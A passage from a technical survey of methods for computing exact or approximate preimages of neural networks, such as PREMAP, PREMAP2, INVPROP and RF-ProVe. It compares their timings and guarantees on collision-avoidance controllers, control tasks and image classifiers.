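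Once the method wrongly marks a state as reachable, it also marks every state that could follow from it, so the error can grow with each step. If each step made the set 1 per cent too large and these errors multiplied, the set would be 49 per cent too large after 40 steps, roughly the length of an encounter. At 5 per cent per step, it would be seven times its true size. These figures are only a rough guide, because the actual growth depends on how the aircraft move and how much the wrongly marked states overlap with reachable ones.

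Exact preimages remove this source of error. Matoba and Fleuret propose computing the preimage Pᵢ of each of the five advisories once, before the analysis begins. If R_{t−1} is the set of states that the encounter can reach after t − 1 steps, the next set is

R_t = Ψ(1, P₁ ∩ R_{t−1}) ∪ … ∪ Ψ(5, P₅ ∩ R_{t−1}).

Each state now leads only to the states that its own advisory allows. Matoba and Fleuret call the algorithm exact because it never counts a state as reachable when the encounter can't reach it. This requires computing Ψ exactly too. In HorizontalCAS, the aircraft's new positions depend on sines and cosines of their turning angles, so a polytope of states generally has curved sides after one step. Unless the program can represent curved sets, it has to approximate them, and the approximation errors could also grow.

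Matoba and Fleuret do not report a run of this algorithm, so its advantage over the grid remains a reasonable prediction. Julian and Kochenderfer proved their system safe with an uneven grid, under limits on how sharply the aircraft could turn. When they relaxed these limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Exact preimages would be most useful for checking such encounters, because they could show whether a predicted danger comes only from cells that straddle a boundary.

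### Counting the patterns

How much computation the exact method needs depends on how many activation patterns it has to process. The 125 ReLU neurons in each HorizontalCAS network allow about 4 × 10³⁷ patterns.

Matoba and Fleuret reduced this number by training smaller networks. Julian and Kochenderfer's networks learn the score of every advisory, but only the highest score affects the advice, so Matoba and Fleuret trained theirs to predict the best advisory directly. Their networks had two layers of 25 neurons and matched the 97 to 98 per cent accuracy of the five-layer networks.

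They also used the symmetry between left and right. If the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", reflecting an encounter in a mirror swaps the left and right advisories and changes nothing else, so the network needs to learn only half of the encounters. This allowed a single layer of 24 neurons, which has about 17 million patterns, to reach more than 97 per cent accuracy.

Matoba and Fleuret plot exact preimages for an even smaller network, with 16 neurons and an accuracy of about 96 per cent. They fixed the angle ψ, which made its contribution to each neuron constant and left only two inputs. The plot shows the exact region for each advisory at that one angle.

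Many patterns never occur. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. The k-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so it adds at most k new pieces. In total, n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n(n + 1)/2 pieces. For 16 neurons, that is at most 137 pieces, compared with 65,536 conceivable patterns. With three inputs, the limit is 697. Networks with more layers can have more pieces, but Matoba and Fleuret cite work by Hanin and Rolnick and by Serra and colleagues showing that not every pattern can occur. In Forets and Schilling's experiments, most of the sets were also empty.

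When a single layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, every pattern can occur with suitable weights. The limit for two or three inputs therefore does not apply to image classifiers with thousands of inputs.

### Time spent on empty sets

Zhang and colleagues later timed the exact method on the parking network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Computing one lot's preimage took an average of 3,175 seconds, or about 53 minutes. For a set of networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, the average was 6,363 seconds. The method could not handle controllers with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, although faster approximate methods could.

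The preimages of the four parking lots contain 10, 20, 7 and 15 polytopes, but each took between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds to compute, so the time hardly depends on the number of polytopes. The network's 20 neurons allow 1,048,576 patterns, and checking them all at 0.003 seconds each would take about as long. The program probably spends nearly all of its time on patterns that turn out to be empty.

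Working backwards makes this waste hard to avoid, because the algorithm inverts a late layer before it has computed which values the earlier layers can produce. Suppose a network has one input and a hidden layer of 10 neurons. Each neuron switches at most once as the input increases, so at most 11 patterns occur. But the rule for inverting a ReLU layer covers all 1,024, and the algorithm may not detect that a set is empty until it substitutes the formula for the input.

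These timings also cast doubt on Matoba and Fleuret's conjecture that computing a preimage takes about as much work as one verification. If it does, their algorithm would need about as much work as five verifications, one for each advisory, while the grid method may need five for every reachable cell. The two tasks may take similar work in the worst case, but verifying one small cell is rarely that hard. Most neurons are always on or always off across the cell, and a single bound can rule out thousands of activation patterns. Computing a preimage over the whole domain involves far more undecided neurons, and the algorithm has to list every piece of the result.

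### Other ways to work backwards

Forets and Schilling use almost the same backward algorithm, but for any piecewise linear activation function, including the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. They also simplify the computation for pieces on which the activation is constant. When all neurons in a ReLU layer are off, the layer outputs a vector of zeros, so the program only has to check whether that vector is in the target set. If it is, the whole piece belongs to the preimage, and otherwise none of it does.

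One of their examples shows how a backward computation can find inputs that ordinary testing might miss. They trained a network with one input and two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate x²/20, using examples with x between −20 and 20. They then computed every input whose output lies between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. These inputs formed exactly two intervals, −80.88 to −77.35 and 68.46 to 71.48. For the true function, the intervals are −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83. The network kept the general shape of the curve but lost its symmetry, and a tester would not have known where to look for these outputs.

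In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Nancy, Maillet and Barbier (2022) keep the output as a symbol instead of choosing a particular set at the start. They derive formulas that give every input that produces a chosen output, so one computation can be reused for many outputs.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation. Their method solves the inequalities by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by pairing each of its lower limits with each of its upper limits. Ten lower and ten upper limits become 100 inequalities. If half of those are lower limits on the next variable and half are upper limits, removing that variable produces 2,500. Nancy and colleagues calculate that the running time is doubly exponential in the worst case, and suggest computing only some of the solution sets in practice.

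### Moving forwards from real inputs

A program can avoid most empty patterns by starting from an actual input. Zhang and colleagues mention an exact method by Vincent and Schwager (2021), which moves from one polytope to its neighbours. In the two-neuron network, we could start at (0.8, 0), where both neurons are on. The piece around this input ends at the diagonals x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁. Crossing x₂ = x₁ turns the second neuron off, and crossing x₂ = −x₁ turns the first off, so each crossing leads directly to a pattern that occurs. The work then depends on the number of pieces that exist, not on the number of conceivable patterns. The search must also cross pieces outside the preimage, or it could miss a separate part of a disconnected region.

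Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur, in *SyReNN*, also work forwards, on a line or a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. In the two-dimensional case, their program starts with a polygon and processes the layers in order. Linear layers leave the polygon whole. At a ReLU layer, the program calculates each neuron's sum at the polygon's corners. If a neuron's sum is positive at some corners and negative at others, the neuron switches inside the polygon, and the program cuts the polygon along the line where the sum is zero. After the last layer, the network is linear on every piece.

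In the example, the program starts with the square. The first neuron cuts it along one diagonal and the second cuts both halves along the other, which leaves four triangles. The right-hand triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with scores of 0, 2 and 2. The score is linear between them, so it reaches 1 halfway along two of the sides, at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Cutting the triangle through these two points gives the same four-sided polytope as the backward method. The left-hand triangle scores 0 at every corner, so the network accepts nothing in it.

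Sotoudeh and colleagues applied the program to one of the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. They fixed the relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft and let only the other aircraft's position vary. In each of eight such slices, the program found between 30,769 and 38,965 linear pieces in about a tenth of a second on a 32-core machine.

For comparison, they covered the same slices with a grid and used DeepPoly, a tool based on linear bounds, to find the advice in each cell. A grid of 25 by 25 cells took about 26 seconds and left most of the interesting area undecided. A grid of 100 by 100 took around seven minutes and still gave only a rough boundary.

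The parking network also has only two inputs and is much smaller, yet the backward method needed about 53 minutes for each preimage. The difference in hardware can hardly explain a gap this large. With two inputs, an exact description can be computed quickly, and most of the backward method's running time seems to come from the order in which it works.

The exact plots of the ACAS Xu network also revealed questionable advice. When an intruder is on the left in one area behind the aircraft, the network can recommend a weak left turn, towards the intruder. In other small regions, it recommends a strong turn when it should recommend a weak one.

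Image classifiers have more pieces per slice, but computing them is still practical. Sotoudeh and colleagues tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with up to 3,604 neurons and found between 7,852 and about 1.5 million pieces. Computing each slice took less than five seconds with a graphics processor. The number of neurons predicted the number of pieces poorly. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1,810 neurons had five times as many pieces as one with 3,000.

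The program uses floating-point arithmetic, so the boundaries it computes can be slightly wrong. Sotoudeh and colleagues suggest checking the result with higher-precision arithmetic when these errors matter.

The number of dimensions is a larger obstacle. A polygon with four corners is easy to store and cut, but a box of 784 pixel values has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Sotoudeh and colleagues give an algorithm for slices of any dimension, but their tool handles only one- and two-dimensional slices. In one MNIST example, the slice is a triangle with a different drawing of the digit 5 at each corner and mixtures of the three drawings inside. The plot shows exactly which mixtures the network misclassifies, but the triangle has no volume in the space of all images, so an adversarial perturbation of one of the drawings would almost certainly produce an image outside it.

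## Bounding a preimage from inside and outside

An exact description of a preimage has to include every piece. A simpler set of inputs with far fewer pieces is often enough, as long as it provably lies inside the preimage (an under-approximation) or provably contains it (an over-approximation). The linear bounds that verifiers compute for a single neighbourhood can be used to produce both.

### From linear bounds to polytopes

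Write the output condition as g(x) ≥ 0. For a classifier, g could be the margin between two scores. Linear relaxation gives two linear functions that enclose g throughout a box of inputs:

a·x + b ≤ g(x) ≤ a′·x + b′.

The function g is at least 0 wherever the lower function is, so the part of the box where a·x + b ≥ 0 is a polytope inside the preimage. The upper function is at least 0 wherever g is, so the part where a′·x + b′ ≥ 0 is a polytope that contains the preimage. If an answer has to score higher than several others, each of the others adds one inequality, and the polytope contains the inputs that satisfy them all. A verifier computes the same lower bound but only checks whether it is positive across the whole box.

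In the two-neuron network, the sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2 over the square. Each neuron's lower line is z, so the score s is at least 2x₁ and the network accepts every input with x₁ ≥ 0.5. These inputs form the inner polytope, which has area 1.0. The whole "accept" region has area 1.25 because it also includes a small triangle at the top and another at the bottom. Each neuron's upper line is (z + 2)/2, which gives s ≤ x₁ + 2. This bound is at least 1 everywhere in the square, so the first outer polytope is the square itself, a valid over-approximation that excludes no inputs.

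The coverage ratio is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. Here it is 0.8 for the inner polytope and 3.2 for the outer one. Both ratios approach 1 as the approximations improve, and deciding neurons improves them:

| Neurons decided | Area of inner polytopes | Area of outer polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1.125 | 2.67 |
| Both | 1.25 | 1.25 |

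Deciding the neuron x₁ − x₂ cuts the square along a diagonal. Where this neuron is off, the score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and requiring its lower bound x₁ + x₂ to be at least 1 gives the top triangle of the "accept" region exactly. Where it is on, the lower bound is still 2x₁, so the inner polytope leaves out the small triangle at the bottom. Deciding the other neuron as well makes both approximations exact.

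Every input in an under-approximation gets the stated output, so its volume gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that do. No input outside an over-approximation gets the output, so engineers can use one to rule out a dangerous output. If an over-approximation of the states that lead to a collision contains no possible starting states, then none of them leads to a collision. An under-approximation could not show this, because dangerous states may lie outside it.

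Zhang and colleagues point out that an over-approximation can't prove that at least a given share of inputs gets the right answer. But it can disprove such a claim, because the true share can't exceed the share that the over-approximation covers.

### How PREMAP refines its polytopes

PREMAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts with one polytope for the whole box and repeats these steps:

1. Pick the region where the approximation is worst.
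2. Cut it in two, either by halving the range of one input or by deciding one neuron.
3. Compute new linear bounds in each part, and adjust their free parameters to improve the polytope's volume.
4. Stop when the coverage ratio reaches a target or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes, so its volume is the sum of their volumes. Stopping early still gives a valid approximation, but a looser one.

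To find the worst region, PREMAP draws random points in each region and compares the fraction that lie in the preimage with the fraction that lie in the polytope. The difference, multiplied by the region's volume, estimates the gap that refinement could reduce. In the example, after the cut along the diagonal, the part where x₁ − x₂ is positive has a gap of 0.125 and the other part has none, so PREMAP would refine the first part.

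Deciding neurons suits the example, because halving the square along either axis leaves the inner area at 1.0. In larger networks with few inputs, halving an input usually works better, since one cut can decide many neurons. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on small controllers. For Cartpole, which balances a pole on a moving cart, halving inputs took 3 polytopes and 4.2 seconds, while deciding neurons took 106 polytopes and 12.6 seconds. For Lunarlander, which lands a simulated spacecraft, halving inputs produced fewer polytopes (36 against 134) but took 35 seconds instead of 14.

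Part of that time goes into choosing which input to split. PREMAP tries halving each input's range and keeps the split that helps most. For an image with 784 pixels, this would need hundreds of parallel computations and could exceed a GPU's memory, so for images PREMAP instead splits the region by whether a neuron is active or inactive. It picks the neuron that divides the region's volume most evenly.

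Neurons in deeper layers are harder to handle because the inputs at which each one switches form a bent surface. PREMAP replaces this surface with a plane between the neuron's lower and upper linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues note that any such plane keeps the polytopes from overlapping. For a guaranteed under-approximation, each polytope must also contain only inputs for which the neuron has the assumed state, so the method may have to leave out a strip around the surface.

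### Optimising volume instead of the worst case

The bounds have free parameters, such as the slope α of each neuron's lower line. In the example, setting both slopes to 1 gives the inner polytope of area 1.0, while setting both to 0.5 gives the constraint x₁ ≥ 1 and a polytope with no area. A verifier adjusts the slopes to raise the bound's minimum, but PREMAP needs slopes that make the polytope large.

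The share of random points that fall in the polytope estimates its volume, but this count changes only when a point crosses an edge. It therefore gives gradient ascent no slope to follow. PREMAP replaces it with a smooth estimate,

(V/N) Σⱼ σ(−log Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ(xⱼ))),

where V is the region's volume, N is the number of points, and gᵢ(xⱼ) is the value of the i-th lower bound at point xⱼ. A point is in the polytope if even the smallest gᵢ is at least 0. The expression −log Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ) is a smooth stand-in for that smallest value, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. For an over-approximation, PREMAP uses the upper bounds and makes the estimate as small as possible.

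PREMAP uses the same smoothing to choose which input to halve. Early inner polytopes are often empty, so their volume is zero whichever input the program tries, but the smooth score still shows which cut brings the bounds closer to the preimage. On the controllers, using this score instead of plain volume reduced the number of inner polytopes by 44 per cent on average and the computing time by 51 per cent.

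After deciding a neuron, PREMAP also adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, the β of β-CROWN, this time to improve the volume. Where the neuron's sum z is at least 0, PREMAP subtracts βz from the lower bound. This can't help in the example, because the bound is already linear in the inputs and the subtraction only lowers it. In a deeper network, the subtraction can cancel terms before the backward calculation reaches earlier undecided neurons, which reduces the error from relaxing them.

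Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons. They let each pixel of an image change by up to ε and looked for the part of the resulting neighbourhood in which the network provably gives the right label, aiming for a coverage ratio of 0.75.

| ε | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 polytopes, 3 s | 2 polytopes, 3 s |
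| 0.07 | 247 polytopes, 131 s | 40 polytopes, 29 s |
| 0.08 | 522 polytopes, 306 s | 290 polytopes, 218 s |
| 0.09 | Coverage 0.165 after 507 s | 563 polytopes, 366 s |

For over-approximations the multipliers made almost no difference, because the optimiser left nearly all of them close to zero.

### What the approximations cost

Tolerating a small approximation error saves a lot of time on the four-lot parking network. The exact method took 53 minutes for each lot, while PREMAP took about 1.1 seconds for an under-approximation with a coverage ratio of 0.945 and about the same for an over-approximation with a ratio of 1.081. Each approximation used three or four polytopes, compared with an average of 13 for the exact method.

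On the vertical collision-avoidance networks, PREMAP's under-approximations averaged 15 polytopes and 10.8 seconds, with a ratio of 0.908. The exact preimages averaged 131 polytopes and took nearly two hours each. A single outer polytope was enough for a ratio of 1.041. For another advisory, one of the nine networks needed 191 outer polytopes and 108 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the larger controllers, which the exact method could not handle. They widened the range of one input and kept the target ratio for the under-approximation at 0.75. One of these controllers, Dubinsrejoin, guides an aircraft back into formation behind a leader.

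| Controller | Hidden neurons | Width of the varied input | Inner polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 4 inputs | 128 | 1, 1.5, 2 | 25, 42, 66 | 13, 20, 31 s |
| Lunarlander, 8 inputs | 128 | 1, 2, 4 | 18, 67, 97 | 14, 48, 76 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, 8 inputs | 512 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 211, 409, 677 | 183, 324, 590 s |

The number of polytopes grows roughly in proportion to the width, but only one input changes in each test. If doubling the range of any input doubled the number of polytopes, doubling all eight ranges would multiply it by 256. Over-approximations of the same preimages needed fewer polytopes, at most 90, for a target ratio of 1.25.

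### Using the output condition to tighten the bounds

Linear bounds are loose when the input box is large, because each neuron's sum then has a wide range. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) present INVPROP, which narrows these ranges by ignoring inputs that don't satisfy the output condition. It can ignore them because it computes an over-approximation, which only has to contain the inputs that do satisfy the condition.

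Write the condition as Hf(x) + d ≤ 0, with one row for each inequality. To find a flat side of the over-approximation, INVPROP chooses a direction c and looks for a lower limit on c·x over the preimage. For any list of multipliers γ ≥ 0,

min over the preimage of c·x ≥ min over the box of [c·x + γ·(Hf(x) + d)].

The inequality holds because the added term is never positive on the preimage. The right-hand side no longer has a condition on the output, so ordinary linear bounds can handle it. INVPROP adjusts γ to raise the lower bound as far as possible, and uses the same technique to narrow the range of every neuron. A narrower range in one layer can tighten the ranges in both earlier and later layers, so the method passes through the whole network repeatedly.

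The left half of the example square shows why repetition helps. There x₁ runs from −1 to 0, and the upper bound on the score allows acceptance only where x₁ ≥ −0.5. Recomputing the neurons' ranges with this limit gives x₁ ≥ −0.25, the next round gives x₁ ≥ −0.125, and each round after that halves the remaining width. The limit approaches 0, which is correct because the network accepts only (0, 1) and (0, −1) in this half. On one control task, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated rounds shrank the over-approximation's volume by about four orders of magnitude.

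Without splitting the inputs, INVPROP can't do better than the smallest convex set that contains the preimage. For the example's "accept" region, that set is the right half of the square, with area 2.0. To get a closer fit, Kotha and colleagues combine INVPROP with branch and bound, which splits the inputs. They compare their method with an earlier one for finding the states from which a controller could reach an unsafe region. In one case, they report over-approximations more than 2,500 times tighter, computed in less than half the time.

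Zhang and colleagues compared INVPROP with PREMAP. On the parking network, INVPROP was slightly faster and its over-approximations were slightly tighter. PREMAP did much better on Dubinsrejoin, reaching a ratio of 1.232 in 9 seconds, while INVPROP reached only 1.876 in 361 seconds. On Cartpole, PREMAP took 6 seconds and INVPROP took 225, but INVPROP reached a tighter ratio (1.119 against 1.242), so the times are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's advantage to how it chooses regions and cuts. They add that INVPROP's computation grows with the square of the network's depth when it refines every layer, and they suggest combining the two methods.

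Zhang and colleagues also describe an older approach by Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), which uses interpolation from mathematical logic. If two sets of conditions can't both hold, an interpolant is a condition that follows from the first and contradicts the second. When the first set describes inputs that produce the wanted output and the second describes inputs known to produce something else, a simple interpolant contains all of the first group of inputs and none of the second. Zhang and colleagues report that the method's complexity is exponential in the number of hidden neurons. Linear bounds avoid this for a first approximation, but refining them until they are exact can still require checking exponentially many cases.

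### PREMAP2 and its speed-ups

PREMAP has difficulty with convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in one layer. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PREMAP2, which splits the problem by whether individual neurons are active or inactive and makes four main changes to the procedure.

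- **Choice of neuron.** PREMAP's rule of dividing the volume evenly does not consider how much the bounds will improve. PREMAP2 scores neurons mainly by how much error their relaxation adds to the bound on the output.
- **Tighter ranges.** After deciding a neuron, PREMAP2 updates the ranges in later layers and also works backwards. If a cut requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and neither input can exceed 1, for example, both must be at least 0.5.
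- **Fresh samples.** PREMAP draws all its random points at the start, so ten even cuts reduce 10,000 points to about ten per region. PREMAP2 draws more when a region runs low.
- **Shortcuts.** When none of the points in a branch lie in the preimage, PREMAP2 skips the expensive optimisation for an under-approximation there. A wrong guess loses some coverage but can't admit a wrong input.

Switching these changes off one at a time showed that the new choice of neuron helped most, followed by the shortcuts. The tighter ranges had only a minor effect because computing them also takes time, especially in convolutional networks.

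Björklund and colleagues report speed-ups of at least ten times on control tasks. Their comparison runs PREMAP by fixing neurons as active or inactive, even where halving the input ranges works better for it. The table also includes Zhang and colleagues' earlier results for the same input ranges, obtained on different hardware. Each entry gives the under-approximation's coverage ratio, with a target of 0.75, and the time taken.

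| Controller | PREMAP, halving inputs | PREMAP, deciding neurons | PREMAP2, deciding neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.755 in 31 s | 0.266 in 600 s | 0.776 in 21 s |
| Lunarlander | 0.751 in 48 s | 0.488 in 600 s | 0.750 in 30 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 0.751 in 183 s | 0.000 in 600 s | 0.465 in 596 s |

PREMAP2 is far better than PREMAP at deciding neurons. Compared with PREMAP's better setting, it did only about one and a half times as well on the first two controllers, and it did worse on Dubinsrejoin. On the parking and collision networks, PREMAP2 computed under-approximations four to five times as fast as PREMAP did when deciding neurons.

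The improvement matters more for images, where halving inputs is impractical. Björklund and colleagues let a small rectangle of pixels in a traffic-sign photograph take any colours and aimed for a ratio of 0.9 within ten minutes. The share of under-approximations that reached the target rose from 50 to 85 per cent for a fully connected network and from 36 to 70 per cent for a convolutional one. They had tuned the neuron scoring on the same kinds of task, which may inflate these figures slightly.

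### Why exact counting is so hard

Verification checks whether any input produces a certain output, while measuring a preimage means finding how much of the input space such inputs fill, which is closer to counting them. Counting problems form a class called #P, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Marzari and others that computing exact preimages is #P-hard.

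Measuring a preimage is hard because networks can encode logical formulas, which is also why verification is NP-complete. If each assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula adds a small box of the same size to the preimage, you can find the number of such assignments from the preimage's volume. Counting them can be hard even when finding one is easy.

Marzari and colleagues argue that #P-hardness also limits methods that approximate the preimage with proofs, and that probabilistic methods are therefore necessary. The argument is missing a step, because the hardness result concerns exact answers, and random sampling can easily estimate a volume to within a percentage point. PREMAP's task is hard because it must prove something about every input in its polytopes. A method that found an inner polytope whenever the preimage had any volume would in effect solve the yes-or-no verification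 problem, which is already NP-complete.

### Boxes that are probably right

RF-ProVe, a method by Marzari and colleagues, seeks a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof for each input. It aims to return boxes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, cover a chosen share of the preimage and have at most a small share of their inputs outside it.

It begins by running the network on 20,000 random inputs and training many small decision trees on the answers. Each tree divides the input space into boxes by asking questions such as whether x₁ is below 0.3. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training input had the wanted output. Some of these are pure only by luck, so the program draws

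n = ln δ / ln R

new inputs from each box and discards the box if even one has the wrong output. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a box whose share of right inputs is below R then passes with probability less than δ. With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379.

On Lunarlander, the test cut the share of wrong inputs in the boxes from 3.54 to 0.3 per cent and the number of boxes from 190 to 42. On Dubinsrejoin, RF-ProVe covered 90 per cent of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and 0.3 per cent of the inputs in them were wrong. PREMAP covered 79 per cent with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds, with no wrong inputs. Marzari and colleagues did not include PREMAP2 in the comparison.

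The guarantee applies to one box at a time, so if the program tested 8,000 boxes that all fell short of R, up to about eight could be expected to pass. Keeping the chance of any such error below 0.001 would take about 3,200 samples per box. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without new samples if it already contains n training inputs. These inputs are not an independent test, because the tree chose the box on the basis that they were right.

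The theorem about coverage has stronger conditions. It assumes the preimage consists of axis-aligned boxes, each at least three grid steps wide, although the preimages of ReLU networks generally have slanted sides. It also requires enough training inputs to put about n of them in every grid cell. At the tree depth Marzari and colleagues used, a grid step is 1/32 of each input's range. For a network with eight inputs, the theorem requires more than 10¹⁵ training inputs, but the experiments used 20,000. The coverage figures for RF-ProVe therefore come from a separate estimate based on random samples rather than from the theorem.

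Even a correct guarantee limits only the share of inputs in a box that the network gets wrong, so it offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the input. The same is true of a noise test that finds no errors.

### Where sampling comes back in

All these methods use random samples, although random testing around an image can miss almost every unstable input. PREMAP's proof about each polytope still holds, because the samples affect which region the program cuts and which slopes it chooses, and the linear bounds are valid for any permitted choice. A poor set of samples produces small inner polytopes or large outer ones.

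The coverage ratio depends on the volume of the true preimage, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. PREMAP estimates that volume by Monte Carlo, from the share of random points that land in the preimage. Zhang and colleagues say that sampling does not affect their "deterministic volume guarantees" because it only guides the search. That is true of their rule for choosing regions, but their program also uses estimated volumes to decide when to stop.

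The distinction matters when they use PREMAP to prove that at least a required share of inputs gets the right output. Their soundness proof assumes the exact volume of the polytopes, but the procedure as written compares an estimate with the required share. In two of their three examples, the required share is 90 per cent and the reported result is 90.0 per cent. If that result came from 10,000 samples, its standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could easily be just below 90 per cent.

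For networks with few inputs, exact volume calculation is practical and would repair the proof. It would also give a guaranteed lower bound on coverage without measuring the preimage. The preimage is never larger than an over-approximation, so the inner volume divided by the outer volume can't exceed the fraction of the preimage that the under-approximation covers. For the parking network, dividing the average ratios, 0.945 by 1.081, would give a lower bound of roughly 0.87.

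Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that their volumes are not exact and add confidence intervals to PREMAP2. They use the bootstrap, which draws new sets of points from the existing ones, allowing repeats, recalculates the volumes for each set, and estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the results. With 2,000 samples, most of their 90 per cent intervals were less than one percentage point wide. They checked that the original estimates fell within the intervals, but both come from the same samples, so this does not show how often the intervals contain the true volume.

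The bootstrap also fails when all 2,000 points lie in the polytopes. Every new set drawn from them will too, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100 per cent. By the rule of three, there could still be a gap of up to 0.15 per cent.

Marzari and colleagues object that PREMAP has to check its coverage by sampling while it runs, because no theorem guarantees it. Their own program does the same, and they used 10,000 samples to estimate coverage for all the approximate methods in their comparison. The methods differ more in what they claim about the inputs they return:

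| Method | An input in the returned set has the wanted output | Coverage of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | Proved, for an under-approximation | Estimated |
| PREMAP2 | Proved, for an under-approximation | Estimated, with a bootstrap interval |
| RF-ProVe | Likely: at least a share R of each box, with stated confidence | Estimated; the theorem's conditions do not hold in the experiments |

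An estimate of coverage is good enough for judging how much of a region remains unexplained, but not for determining whether an image is stable. Zhang and colleagues tested an MNIST image whose pixels could each change by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN had not reached an answer after 267 seconds. PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered 100 per cent of the neighbourhood, "up to sampling error". With 10,000 samples, the estimate could be 100 per cent even if the polytopes missed 0.03 per cent of the neighbourhood, and adversarial perturbations can occupy a much smaller share than that.

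## What preimages have been used for, and their limits

A preimage is worth computing if it answers a question that random sampling or a yes-or-no proof can't answer with less computation. Researchers have tried preimages on controllers, image classifiers, an income predictor and a small racing car, and some of these applications meet that standard better than others.

### How much of a region gets the right answer

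A verifier answers "no" if a single input in a region gets the wrong output, even if all the others get the right one. Zhang and colleagues used PREMAP to check a weaker property, that at least a share p of the region I produces an output in the set O:

vol(f⁻¹(O) ∩ I) / vol(I) ≥ p.

They set p to 0.9 and tested three controllers in situations where the right action is clear.

| Controller | Situation | Right action | Polytopes | Time |
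|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | Own aircraft climbing, intruder below and descending | "Clear of conflict" | 6 | 5.6 s |
| Cartpole | Cart right of centre and moving right, pole tilted slightly right | Push left | 11 | 12.1 s |
| Lunarlander | Lander left of the pad, moving right and falling fast | Fire main engine | 120 | 429 s |

PREMAP reached the required share in all three cases. It uses sampling only to guide its search, and its guarantee is based on the exact volume of the polytopes, which do not overlap.

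Sampling alone would have estimated the share faster, because networks this small can process thousands of random states almost at once. The polytopes add a set of states that all provably get the right action and, if their volumes are computed exactly, a guaranteed lower limit on the share. Neither sampling nor a verifier provides such a set. On another Cartpole region, α,β-CROWN took 6.9 seconds to return "no", while PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes that cover an estimated 94.9 per cent of the states with the right output.

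The states outside the polytopes still matter because, in the Lunarlander test, they could include those in which the lander is falling fastest. An engineer can use the polytopes, but not a percentage, to work out where to look for such states.

### Patches on images

The patches in the PREMAP2 tests by Björklund and colleagues represented stickers or graffiti that hide part of an image. The patches ranged from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels in 32×32 images, so between 27 and 108 colour values could vary freely.

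The table gives the share of traffic-sign tests that reached the target of 90 per cent coverage within ten minutes. It also includes ProbSpec, a method by Boetius and colleagues that splits only the inputs, and gives separate figures for hard tests. A test is hard if at least one of the methods had to split the problem.

| Network | Method | All tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 50% | 32% |
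| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 85% | 79% |
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 29% | 4% |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 36% | 30% |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 70% | 68% |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 13% | 5% |

Björklund and colleagues plot the computing times for house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs but give no completion rates. On traffic signs and house numbers, patches near the centre, where the sign or digit is, took longer than patches near the edge. The difficulty can also rise suddenly with patch size. On an MNIST classifier, Zhang and colleagues needed one polytope to cover every colouring of a central 3×3 patch, but 678 polytopes covered only 43 per cent of the preimage for a 4×4 patch.

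If even one colouring of a patch changes the label, a verifier can only return "no". The polytopes show how much of the colour space is still safe, and every colouring inside them is proven safe. But coverage of 90 per cent does not protect against someone who chooses the colours. For a 6×6 patch, the colourings in which all 108 values are darker than mid-grey make up only about 3 × 10⁻³³ of the volume, so a set of polytopes could cover 99.99 per cent of the volume and still leave out all of them. To rule out an attack, the polytopes must cover every colouring, and in that case a verifier could have returned "yes".

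Björklund and colleagues also moved a 4×4 patch across an image to find which parts matter most to the classification. At each position they estimated the share of colourings that keep the label, with a low share marking an important part. They tested this on composite images, each containing one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures. The positions with reduced shares were always in the quarter with the sign, but in about a fifth of the images they found no patch that changed the label. When they added PREMAP2's computing time as a second criterion, the results came close to those of SHAP, the best of the three standard explanation methods they compared.

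Sampling could have produced most of this map, because the shares of the true preimage are estimated from random colourings without using the polytopes. Only the ranking by computing time needs PREMAP2, which can take ten minutes for each position. The standard methods took at most a couple of seconds.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The noise images described earlier show that a classifier can be confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data. One remedy is to add an output meaning "unfamiliar" and train the classifier to choose it for artificial outliers. Kotha and colleagues tested whether such a network had learned to reject inputs far from its training data. Their network had two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two familiar classes that formed separate clusters.

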